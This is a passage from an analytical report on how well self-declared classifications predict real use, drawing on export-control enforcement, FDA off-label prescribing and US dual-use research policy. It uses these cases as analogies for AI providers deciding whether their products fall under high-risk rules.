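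The choice of companies probably pushes the figures up as well. In 2025 the inspectors concentrated on priority sites and on audits prompted by intelligence, and targeted audits can't measure the error rate among all licence holders. Targeting also makes trends hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025, the non-compliant share rose from 15% to 24% on first checks but fell from 22% to 18% on routine ones. These shifts may reflect changes in exporters' compliance or in which companies the inspectors picked. The 15% was also only seven companies out of 47.

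The inspections miss one important group of errors, those of companies that wrongly conclude their product isn't controlled. These companies never apply for a licence, so the inspectors have no reason to visit. A company that calls its CV tool a general document summariser could stay out of the EU's AI database in much the same way. An inspector who works from a list of declarations will mostly find errors in them, and will miss the companies that should have declared and didn't.

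British customs officers catch some of these exporters at the border. In 2025 they seized strategic goods 172 times because the exports breached licensing rules or embargoes. In another 77 cases they stopped goods that were not on a control list because of a risk that they would be used for illicit military purposes or in weapons of mass destruction. Exporters also made 267 voluntary disclosures to the customs authority that year, and it sent 212 warning letters as a result of disclosures. These counts can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many wrongful exports went unnoticed.

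The revisits are more informative about why companies fail. Inspectors aim to return within six to eight months to a site they have found non-compliant. In 2025 they made 60 revisits, finding everything in order at 38 and the company non-compliant again at only five. If most of the original failures had been deliberate, a warning letter would probably not have fixed so many of them. But a dishonest company might tidy up its files for a visit it knew was coming. Inspectors also advise companies to surrender licences that don't cover their exports, which removes an error without teaching anyone to classify. Even so, the results are consistent with many exporters misunderstanding the conditions or keeping poor records, and improving when someone shows them what is wrong.

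### A closer measure from Canadian customs

Canadian importers must give each product a tariff code, which determines the duty they pay. An audit found that importers had misclassified goods more than 20% of the time, according to the Auditor General's side in parliamentary evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca. The figure came from the border agency's checks on specific goods over 15 years.

This figure is closer to a classification error rate than the British results are, because the officers were checking the code itself. But it is historical and covers only the goods the agency looked at. The witness didn't think there was any information on whether some kinds of goods were misclassified more often than others. Tariff codes also differ from export control codes, and importers have an incentive to get them wrong that exporters don't have, because a different code may carry a lower duty.

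Importers chose the wrong code for a fifth of the goods that officers checked, even though a shipment of shoes or bicycle parts doesn't change after the importer describes it, and its code depends mainly on what it is and what it is made of. AI developers are unlikely to do much better with categories that depend on how customers will use a product.

### The right code and the wrong conclusion

An exporter can choose the correct code and still break the law by misjudging whether American rules apply, as the American manufacturer Applied Materials did. The company makes ion implanters, machines that chipmakers use to fire charged atoms into silicon. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials classified the equipment under code 3B991, the same code BIS uses throughout the order.

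Until September 2020, Applied Materials built the main modules in Massachusetts and shipped them directly to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. On 25 September, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that such shipments now needed a licence. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. Applied Materials applied for licences and, while it waited, began sending partly built modules to South Korea, where workers finished and tested them before sending them on to China.

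The company's trade compliance group reasoned that this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. It drew up a checklist that gave a lot of weight to hours of labour in Korea. The compliance software blocked every shipment to SMIC, and staff overrode the block by hand when a shipment passed the checklist. But substantial transformation is a customs law test that isn't in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the equipment was still American, because production had begun in Massachusetts and virtually all the parts had come from there.

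The order lists 56 violations, two of them attempts, involving equipment worth about $126 million. The company agreed to pay $252.5 million, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest penalty in its history. The company must also complete two internal audits of its exports to China and could lose its export privileges if it doesn't.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS also describes the company's reading as a misunderstanding, and none of the charges is for a false statement about the buyer. But the company was experienced with export licensing, having applied for more than 1,100 licences. It had started planning the Korean route in the spring of 2020, before it needed a licence for SMIC, in case restrictions came. Ion implanter sales of between $112 million and $150 million a year were at stake, and managers worried that SMIC would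 turn to foreign competitors. The day after the BIS letter arrived, one manager wrote that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

The people who drew up the checklist may have sincerely believed in it, but a legal theory is easier to believe when the alternative is losing a large customer. A regulator who tries to separate honest errors from dishonest ones will have trouble with this case, and probably with many AI companies that have a product to launch and a plausible argument for the less regulated category. The usual remedy for honest confusion is better guidance, which was available here because BIS's regulations allow an exporter to ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence.

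*BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026), a law-firm summary, describes two other recent settlements that help distinguish the kinds of error. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, undervalued the American parts in products it shipped from Sweden to China, and so concluded that some of the products fell outside the American rules. Its $1 million settlement also covered missing records and shipments to a listed address. Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million after its Shanghai business caused the transfer of more than 800 items, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a SMIC company in Beijing. The items were EAR99 goods, which usually need no licence, but the transfers were unlawful because of who the customer was.

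Two of the three companies wrongly decided that the rules didn't apply to them, and the third supplied a restricted customer. Picking the wrong number from the control list wasn't the main problem in any of the cases. Three settlements can't show how common each kind of error is, since BIS chooses which cases to pursue. But they suggest that an audit that only compared products with codes would miss some of the most expensive mistakes. An auditor of AI systems would similarly need to check whether providers chose the right entry on the high-risk list, and whether those who thought the list didn't apply to them were right.

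### Did the buyer tell the truth?

A false statement about end use is a separate problem from misclassification, and it often comes from someone other than the exporter. In the camera example, the American company might classify its product correctly and pass on the distributor's assurances in good faith, and the distributor might then resell the cameras to an army. Checking the cameras against the list would not reveal that the assurances were false.

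BIS looks for this with end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official tries to establish before shipment that the buyer is legitimate. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended. The result is favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the official couldn't complete the check).

Such visits are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against about 9.35 million exports, or roughly one for every 14,600. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because BIS has no authority over most US exports and many of the rest pose little risk. But the auditors found that BIS had lost track of some verifications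 it had approved. Ninety-nine remained open in its computer system for months or years, and 23 of those had never taken place. Management learned of this from the audit, partly because the system can't send reminders.

The China audit doesn't say how many checks had bad results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), on controls against Russia and Belarus, does. It covers 676 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, many of them on buyers in other countries who might pass goods on:

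| Result | Number of checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

BIS replied that almost 20% of the checks had not been favourable, and took this as a sign that the checks work. However, most of that 20% were unverified cases. In some of these, an official may simply have been unable to get into a building. Others look much more suspicious, such as a company that didn't answer the request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. If all the favourable ratings were correct, between 6% and 20% of the checks would have involved a real problem, depending on how many of the unverified cases did.

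Even that range applies only to the buyers BIS chose, and it chose them inconsistently. When auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks, most gave no indication that they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one didn't know them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None had carried out a risk assessment. Well-targeted checks should find more violations than random ones, but nobody can say how many more when each specialist picks targets differently.

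The favourable ratings are also somewhat doubtful. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find even the report of the visit. Supervisors had been approving ratings without seeing the evidence behind them.

The people who make the visits may also have conflicting duties. During the Russia audit period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst, stationed in ten places around the world. Where it has no officer, it may ask staff from another part of the Commerce Department to do the check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a separate report on firearms with the same title, warns that these staff mainly work to promote American exports. The same person might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and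 later have to judge whether that distributor is trustworthy.

A bad result from a check should at least make the next sale harder, because BIS uses a watch list to pick out licence applications for closer scrutiny. In the Russia audit, specialists had failed to put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on that list, and they added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One party waited 706 days to be added. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to a preliminary investigation, although the bureau's rules required one.

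## Does the use on a drug's label predict how the drug is used?

A drug's label often doesn't predict how the drug is used. In the main American studies, between 21% and 44% of prescriptions were for a use that the regulator had not approved, and for a few common drugs the share was above 80%. Researchers can check drug labels against millions of prescriptions, whereas export officials seldom learn what a buyer did with a shipment. Unapproved use doesn't by itself show that the maker was dishonest or that patients came to harm.

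### Whom the label restricts

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which the label lists. According to the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, a company must specify each intended use when it applies for approval. It may then promote the drug only for the approved uses. Promoting it for any other use makes the drug "misbranded", and selling a misbranded drug is an offence.

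The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, as *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer* explains, so a doctor can legally prescribe an approved drug for any use not on its label. This off-label use includes giving the drug to a different group of patients or at a different dose. A psychiatrist can prescribe an epilepsy drug for bipolar disorder, but the manufacturer may be breaking the law if its sales representative suggests that use to the psychiatrist.

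The label therefore restricts the company that wrote it more than the people who use the drug, whereas an AI developer's usage policy mainly restricts customers.

### How officials find a use the maker hasn't declared

A company's wording alone doesn't determine a product's intended use. For medical devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those responsible for the label, and a parallel section covers drugs. Officials can infer that intent from what the company said, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributed it.

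FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), the rule that produced the current wording, defends this approach against commenters who wanted only promotional claims to count. The FDA cites decades of court cases in which sellers' claims and circumstances pointed in different directions:

- One seller labelled its products as "incense" and "not for drug use". A court found that they were drugs because the circumstances showed that the seller meant them as substitutes for cocaine.
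- In another case, the government accused people of selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The balloons had no labels, but the court reasoned that the setting told buyers all they needed to know, and that the missing labels might even strengthen the case.
- An importer deleted references to a psychoactive ingredient from its website. The FDA treated the pattern of deletions as evidence of what the product was for.

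A seller's claims still matter most for a product that has no particular effect on the body. In one case, honey counted as a drug because its seller advertised it as a cure for various diseases. But a seller whose product does have a real effect can't escape regulation just by not mentioning the effect.

A harder case is a company that sells an approved drug and promotes it only for the approved use, but knows that doctors prescribe it for something else. Under the old regulation, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, a manufacturer that knew of another use had to provide adequate labelling for it. Taken literally, this could have made a company responsible for every off-label use it heard about.

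The FDA proposed to change this in 2015, issued a rule in 2017 that never took effect, and completed the change in August 2021. Under the current text, officials can't conclude that a company intends an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe the product for it. They may still consider that knowledge alongside other evidence, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) notes.

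The protection covers only products that are already lawfully on the market for some medical use, and only a company's knowledge of how health care providers use them. Within those limits it makes sense, because a company that became responsible for a use by learning of it would have a good reason not to look. A rule that treated knowledge as intent would give AI developers the same reason not to monitor their customers' traffic.

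### How often doctors depart from the label

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the best-known American estimate of how often doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The researchers used a nationally representative 2001 survey in which doctors reported which drugs they prescribed and for which diagnoses. According to Dartmouth Medical School (2006), they studied the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others picked at random from commonly used medicines. They sorted each combination of drug and diagnosis into approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with little or none.

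The researchers estimated that 21% of use was off-label, or about 150 million instances in the year. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support, which comes to about 15% of all use of these drugs. The off-label rate varied widely between drugs. It was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and 81% for amitriptyline, an old antidepressant. Apart from the type of drug, few of the characteristics they tested predicted off-label use, so a regulator in 2001 would have had trouble telling in advance which labels would predict use poorly.

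A weakness of nearly all such estimates is that somebody has to work out why the doctor prescribed the drug. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) shows how much the result depends on the method. It used two tests to compare about 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with a database of approved uses. The narrow test required the condition linked to the prescription to match an approved use, and 56% of prescriptions passed. The broad test accepted a match with any condition the patient had, and 75% passed.

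The off-label share was therefore either 44% or 25% for the same patients and drugs, depending on the test. Neither test is obviously right. The broad test would count gabapentin as on-label for a patient with epilepsy who takes it for back pain. The narrow test relies on households telling an interviewer which condition each medicine was for, and people aren't always sure.

Quebec has better records because doctors there must enter the reason for every new prescription, which doctors elsewhere generally don't have to do, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) used these records to follow 46,021 primary care patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according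 to HMP Global Learning Network's *Adverse Events More Common With Off-Label Drug Use*. This is probably the most reliable classification of the three, though it covers family doctors in one province, who may be more cautious than specialists.

Estimates for particular patients and drugs vary even more. Healio's *In ambulatory care, 75% of pediatric off-label drugs used for unapproved conditions* (2019) describes a study of American children by Hoon and colleagues. *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pools 45 studies of children in hospital. HealthDay's *Novel Chemotherapies More Often Used On- Than Off-Label* covers an analysis of ten patented cancer drugs by Conti and colleagues. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) examines trazodone, an antidepressant that many doctors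 prescribe for insomnia.

| What the researchers counted | Off-label share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Children's visits to US doctors' offices, 2006–2015 | 18.5% of visits had at least one off-label order | Healio |
| Prescriptions for children in hospital, worldwide | 56%, including unlicensed medicines | Yuan and colleagues |
| Use of ten cancer drugs by 570 US oncologists | 30% | HealthDay |
| US trazodone prescriptions, 2019 | At least 85% | Kadiyala and colleagues |

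These figures can't be compared directly, because some count visits and others count prescriptions. A literature review, *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, found off-label shares for children ranging from 3.3% outside clinics in Italy to 94% in newborn intensive care in Ireland. So a general figure such as "a fifth of prescriptions are off-label" doesn't help much in judging how far to trust one label in one setting.

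Rewriting the label may not change how doctors prescribe a drug either. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, which found that new policies and labels meant to curb inappropriate use did not reduce prescribing for unsupported conditions.

### Why a gap is not the same as harm

The Quebec patients fared worse overall when they used drugs off-label, as we would expect if off-label use were simply misuse. Eguale and colleagues counted 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, against 12.5 for approved uses. For a thousand patients each taking one drug for a year, that is about 24 adverse events rather than 15. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

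Almost all the excess came from off-label uses without strong evidence, for which the adjusted rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the rate was 10% higher, with a confidence interval from 12% lower to 38% higher. The researchers call this the same risk as for approved uses. That slightly overstates the result, since fewer than a fifth of the off-label prescriptions had strong evidence and the interval doesn't rule out a real difference. But the quality of the evidence seems to matter more than whether the use is on the label.

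The study also can't show that off-label use caused the harm. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, a researcher named Dreischulte points out that patients given drugs off-label may already be more vulnerable, which could be why companies left them out of trials. The study didn't measure how many patients got better, either.

A drug's label can be narrower than good practice for ordinary reasons. A company seeks approval for the uses it has tested, and it may never test the others. Few trials include children, so many drugs have no approved use in them, as HMP Global Learning Network's *Off-Label Prescribing Common in Pediatric Ambulatory Care* explains. A doctor treating a sick child often has to choose between an off-label drug and no drug. Companies also have less incentive to seek approval for a new use late in a drug's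 patent life because they have less time to profit from it, according to *Diminishing clinical impact for post-approval cancer clinical trials*.

In cancer medicine, expert panels fill part of this gap with treatment guidelines. In the study by Conti and colleagues, 30% of use was off-label, but almost half of that (14% of all use) followed the leading American guidelines. ESMO's *Robust Evidence Supports Off label Recommendations in the NCCN Guidelines* reports that researchers re-examined the off-label recommendations and found the evidence for them robust. The FDA later approved some of the recommended uses.

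A drug prescribed for an approved use can still be unsafe for the patient. Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked whether patients had a condition for which the label advised against the drug, and found one in 56% of prescriptions for approved uses and 49% of off-label ones. Both figures look too high to measure bad prescribing, and the same article cites British records in which such conflicts affected about 4 in every 1,000 patients on several drugs. Matching two databases mechanically may turn up many conflicts that a doctor had considered and accepted. An auditor comparing AI declarations with usage data would likewise need to avoid treating every mismatch as misuse.

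### How companies widened the use and kept the label

A drug's use can depart from its label whether or not the maker promotes the unlisted uses, and prescription figures look much the same in both cases. Gabapentin and amitriptyline had almost identical off-label shares in 2001, but gabapentin, under the brand name Neurontin, became a famous case of illegal promotion.

The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993 only as an add-on to other drugs for controlling seizures in people with epilepsy. The manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, then promoted it for other conditions, including bipolar disorder, various kinds of pain, attention deficit disorder and migraine, according to IndustryWeek's *Pfizer Pays $430 Million to Settle Fraud Case*. The FDA noted that the company's own strategic marketing plans were among the evidence of this promotion. The label accurately stated the approved use throughout,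 so checking the label alone would not have revealed the problem.

The case began in 1996, when David Franklin, a former medical liaison at Warner-Lambert, sued (Los Angeles Times, *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing*). In 2004, prosecutors announced a settlement in which Warner-Lambert, by then owned by Pfizer, would plead guilty and pay more than $430 million (Department of Justice, *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million*).

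GlaxoSmithKline's settlement of July 2012 was much larger, at $3 billion, though only about $1.8 billion concerned off-label promotion and related kickbacks. The rest was for withholding safety data, making misleading claims about a diabetes drug, and reporting false prices. The Department of Justice alleged that the company had promoted Paxil, an antidepressant, for patients under 18, although the FDA had never approved it for them. According to prosecutors, the company helped to prepare a journal article that said a trial had shown the drug worked in this group, when it had not, and did not make available two other trials with disappointing results. Since 2004, Paxil's label has warned that antidepressants may increase the risk of suicidal thinking and behaviour in young patients.

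The company also promoted Wellbutrin for weight loss and sexual dysfunction when it was approved only for major depression. Prosecutors described paid speakers, resort meetings and "sham advisory boards". GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty over both drugs, but most of the civil claims remained allegations. The company also had to stop basing its sales staff's pay on sales targets for their territories, a practice the department considered one of the causes of the misconduct. It had promoted Paxil to young patients from 1998 to 2003, so the penalty came almost a decade after that promotion ended.

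In *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011) looked for patterns in 41 complaints that 55 whistleblowers had filed against drug companies. The complaints came from 18 cases that the Department of Justice had joined between 1996 and 2010. Whistleblowers alleged in 35 complaints that the company had promoted its drug for a different disease, in 22 that it had stretched the approved use, for instance from a severe form of a condition to a mild one, and in 14 that it had encouraged unapproved doses.

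Every complaint described promotion aimed at prescribers, and 35 mentioned payments, gifts or other financial incentives for doctors. Doctors who checked the medical literature themselves may not have been much better protected from the promotion. A later study, *Conflict of Interest Reporting by Authors*, found that among authors whom whistleblowers had linked to off-label marketing, only one in seven adequately disclosed the conflict of interest in their articles.

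Twenty-five complaints also alleged that companies concealed their off-label marketing. Lawyers warned staff against the practice, but staff understood the warnings as a way to give the company deniability. Some managers allegedly ordered employees to remove all mention of it from reports. One company marked its material on unapproved uses "do not detail", meaning that it should not be shown to doctors, but used stickers that sales representatives could easily peel off. Another set quotas that its representatives could not meet from the approved use alone, because the disease was too rare, so the quotas were better evidence of the company's intentions than the drug's label was.

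Of the 55 whistleblowers, 50 were sales representatives or managers and five were doctors from outside the companies. Kesselheim and colleagues conclude that nobody else could have exposed many of these practices, because the key conversations took place in doctors' offices and left no record. Their sample can't prove this, because it includes only cases that whistleblowers started. No court tested the allegations at a full trial, either. But Kesselheim and colleagues report that insiders started virtually all the major cases, and nobody seems to have found these schemes first through an inspection or a database.

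The insiders also had a financial reason to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a private citizen can sue a company for causing false claims for government money and keep a share of what the government recovers. Off-label promotion fell under that law because public health programmes paid for many of the prescriptions. An employee who saw salespeople pitching an "office assistant" to private recruitment agencies could not sue under that law unless public money was involved.

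### "For research only"

Some sellers use the label to avoid approval altogether. The FDA lists cases against people who sold cheaper alternatives to Viagra or Botox, with the same active ingredients, under labels such as "herbal" or "for research only". If officials had to accept those labels, sellers could use them to exempt any drug from approval.

The label "research use only" has a legitimate use on diagnostic tests. A manufacturer can sell a kit for research, such as a university study of stored blood samples, without first proving that it diagnoses patients reliably, because nobody's treatment depends on the results. But when a hospital laboratory buys the same kit, with the same label, and sends the results to doctors, a patient may get the wrong treatment.

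In a decision about surgeons' gloves that the FDA cites, the court held that a manufacturer can't merely say it didn't intend a medical use, and that who actually buys the product helps to determine what it is for. On that reasoning, a manufacturer that sells most of its "research" kits to hospital laboratories would have to explain why those sales don't show a medical use. The 2021 protection for mere knowledge wouldn't help, since the kit has no approved medical use.

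In 2025 and 2026, websites also sold peptides to consumers under the "research use only" label. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are the active ingredients of prescription drugs for diabetes and weight loss. The label is much less plausible here, because few consumers do laboratory research. Officials applying the regulation would look at what is in the vial and how the site sells it. A dosing guide by body weight, or syringes offered at checkout, would count for more than the disclaimer.

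An AI developer can write a similar label, such as a notice that a health chatbot doesn't give medical advice. The American approach treats such a notice as one piece of evidence among others. The EU Commission's draft guidelines give a consistent disclaimer much more weight.

### A label that omits a use on purpose

The law allows manufacturers of generic drugs to leave a use off the label even when doctors are widely expected to prescribe the drug for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) explains that a generic normally carries the same label as the brand-name drug. If a patent still protects one of the approved uses, the generic manufacturer can omit that use and sell the drug for the others. This shortened label is called a "skinny label". The manufacturer is still liable if it actively encourages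 doctors to prescribe the drug for the patented use.

The FDA approved Amarin's drug Vascepa in 2012 for people with very high levels of certain fats in their blood. In 2019 it approved the drug for a more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in some patients who already take statins, and Amarin held patents on that use. Hikma launched a generic in 2020 with only the older use on the label. Amarin sued, arguing that Hikma had encouraged the patented use by calling its product "generic Vascepa" and by issuing press releases with sales figures that covered both uses. Amarin also complained that Hikma's label didn't disclaim the cardiovascular use.

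A district court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it because a doctor could plausibly read Hikma's statements as encouraging the patented use. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Hikma. It held that a manufacturer is liable only if it takes affirmative steps designed to encourage the patented use, and that it isn't enough that others read its statements as encouragement. The court called failing to disclaim a use a "mere omission". Renner Otto's *The Critical Footnote in the Supreme Court's Hikma Pharmaceuticals Decision* quotes a footnote in which the court criticised the appeals court's growing focus on how medical providers could read a company's words.

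Hikma had no duty to exclude any use, whereas under paragraph 12 of the EU Commission's draft guidelines, an AI provider's silence can count against it. This difference is easier to accept given who loses in each case. The FDA had already found Vascepa safe and effective for the cardiovascular use, so a patient who takes the generic for it gets a tested treatment, probably at a lower price. Amarin loses sales, and companies may have less reason to look for new uses of old drugs. If an AI provider leaves recruitment out of its documentation, its product may never have been tested for that use, and the rejected applicant loses. *Hikma* was also a patent case that left the FDA's rules on intended use unchanged, so it would be a poor precedent for letting developers stay silent about dangerous uses.

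### What drugs have and AI products lack

Drug labels are poor predictors of use even though medicine has safeguards that most AI products lack. The most important is probably the trial before sale. A patient who takes a drug off-label still takes one that researchers have tested in people, at known doses and with known side effects. Some of that knowledge applies to the new use, though the Paxil warning shows that it doesn't always apply to a new group of patients. Software test results carry over even less. A company that tests its summariser on contracts learns almost nothing about whether the tool treats applicants with career breaks fairly.

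Medicine also has a prescriber, who has professional training, can lose their licence, and takes responsibility for departing from the label. A manager needs no qualification to paste two hundred CVs into an office assistant. Patients know they are taking a drug and can report feeling ill, while a job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Doctors are an imperfect check, however, since many of the whistleblowers described companies paying them. Insurers do not always provide a second check either. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a Swiss study of cancer drugs in which requests for payment were no more likely to succeed when clinical trials supported the treatment.

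Records of actual use are better for drugs in some ways and for AI models in others. Researchers can count prescriptions years later, which is how we know that most trazodone isn't prescribed for depression. But prescription records usually omit the reason for the prescription, so estimates of off-label use for the same set of patients can differ by almost twenty percentage points. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers may have the user's actual request, and a request to rank job applicants for interview leaves little doubt about the purpose. Such a company could know more about off-label use of its product than any drug manufacturer does. Outside researchers, however, have no AI equivalent of the national prescription surveys.

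## Do scientists recognise and report their own dual-use research?

Scientists report some of their own dual-use research, but nobody knows how much they miss. Researchers can compare a drug's label with millions of prescriptions, but when an American scientist decides that a project is harmless, the work usually goes ahead and nobody publishes a second opinion. The US government has also changed its definition of risky research several times since 2012. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, applied a new definition to its grants in 2025, its officials disagreed about which projects met it.

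### From a list of agents to a judgement about consequences

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants to learn how the tuberculosis bacterium survives antibiotics. The results could lead to better drugs, but they might also help someone make the disease harder to treat. As the principal investigator, she leads the project and applies for the grant, so she knows more about the work than any official does, but she also wants the money.

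The first government-wide policy on dual-use research, in 2012, followed a public dispute over two bird flu studies. It covered fifteen agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven kinds of experiment, such as those expected to make an agent more harmful. Officials made the first judgement about which projects the policy covered, because federal agencies had to search the research they funded for projects that matched both lists.

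A second policy, issued in 2014, gave that job to investigators. A scientist who worked with a listed agent had to notify a committee at her university and say whether she thought any of the seven kinds of experiment applied. The committee then decided for itself, and the funding agency had to approve the plan for managing any risks.

The list made the first question easy to answer, since scientists know whether they are working with anthrax. Because of the list, the committee also saw projects that their investigators considered harmless. But the policy missed dangerous work with agents that weren't on the list, such as tuberculosis and all coronaviruses.

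Guidance from 2017 dealt separately with research that might produce more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The funding agency, in practice usually NIH, decided whether to refer a proposal to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. The Government Accountability Office found in a January 2023 review that the department had set no standard for when research could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce such a pathogen. Agencies could therefore interpret the phrase differently, and the department couldn't be sure that it was seeing the right proposals. NIH had referred only a handful since 2017, which could mean that very little such research was happening or that NIH was interpreting the phrase narrowly.

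The 2024 policy would have merged these systems and covered many more agents, but investigators would still have made the first assessment. Gillum and Vogel held a two-day workshop on the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who complained of ambiguous language and a lack of federal guidance they could act on. The participants were specialists in this kind of rule, so an ordinary microbiologist would probably have found the policy even harder to follow. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it.

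The replacement came out in July 2026. It keeps the first judgement with the investigator but adds more people who can overrule her:

| Policy | Who judges first | Who can overrule that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Funding agency | Senior officials at the agency |
| 2014 | Investigator | University committee, then the funding agency |
| 2017 (pandemic pathogens) | Funding agency | Health department committee, for proposals the agency refers |
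| 2024 (withdrawn) | Investigator | University committee, funding agency and, for the most dangerous work, the department |
| 2026 | Investigator, in writing | University, funding agency and a new outside review body |

### The Boston University dispute

People who agree about what happened in a laboratory can still disagree about whether anyone had to report it. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a modified coronavirus that combined parts of two variants. In mice, it was less deadly than the original pandemic strain but deadlier than Omicron, the milder variant then circulating.

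The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had funded the laboratory, had not known about the experiment. Emily Erbelding, an official there, told the news site STAT that the university had not cleared the work with the institute and that the grant applications had not mentioned it. The institute would have wanted to discuss it first.

The university replied that it had no duty to report because it had paid for the experiment itself, and the federal grants had only supported tools and techniques that the laboratory also used for other work. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health authority had approved the research. The university also denied that this was "gain-of-function" research (research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability), because the modified virus killed fewer mice than the original strain.

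The argument was partly about whether a funder's rules cover every experiment that uses laboratory tools its grant paid for, which is unclear. It was also about which strain to compare the virus with. The virus was less dangerous than the original strain but more dangerous than Omicron, and the rules didn't specify which comparison to use. Both sides could therefore reach their conclusions honestly. The scientists had also published the results under their own names, which suggests they weren't trying to hide them.

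Whether the scientists had a duty to report depended on what they could have anticipated before the experiment, but the people who argued about it in public already knew that the mice had died. An auditor who looks at finished projects would also be tempted to think that the investigator should have predicted a surprising result.

### The 2025 search for risky grants

The executive order of May 2025 gave officials a new definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covered work on an infectious agent or toxin that was meant to produce, or did produce, one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to useful treatments, and that could have significant consequences for society. The definition had no list of agents, so it now included the tuberculosis project.

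NIH asked its grant holders to apply this definition to their own research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice of 7 May, told them to look for such work in their ongoing projects. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June on terminating or suspending such research, gave them twelve days, until 30 June, to report any project that met the definition and NIH had not already identified. NIH doesn't appear to have published how many of them reported anything.

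NIH also searched its own grants. It suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025). The statement draws partly on press reports, including one about a letter in which Matthew Memoli, then NIH's deputy director, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Memoli had also overruled the agency's reviewers and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe.

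NIH described the same episode differently in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. It said NIAID staff had been asked for every project that could fall under the definition. They drew up the list but "inappropriately" removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to follow under the new policy.

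The two accounts are compatible, because a list of projects that might meet a definition will always be longer than a list of those that do. Pausing the longer list can be a reasonable precaution, but nobody can tell from the number of paused projects how many investigators misclassified their own work. If the press reports are right, Memoli added roughly a quarter of the suspended projects against the reviewers' advice. That shows disagreement inside NIH, but not which side applied the definition correctly.

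Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, argues that most of the suspended studies only looked for genes that already let the bacterium resist drugs or evade the immune system. NIH had placed twelve of them in the category of conferring resistance. If the group has described the studies correctly, that category seems a poor fit, since the resistance already exists. The American Society for Microbiology made a related objection in a letter on federal biosafety policy, pointing out that the paused research was already under close review.

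Critics of gain-of-function research complained that NIH was stopping too few projects, not too many. In September 2025, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. Both complaints arose within about two months and under the same definition.

### What the 2026 policy asks of investigators

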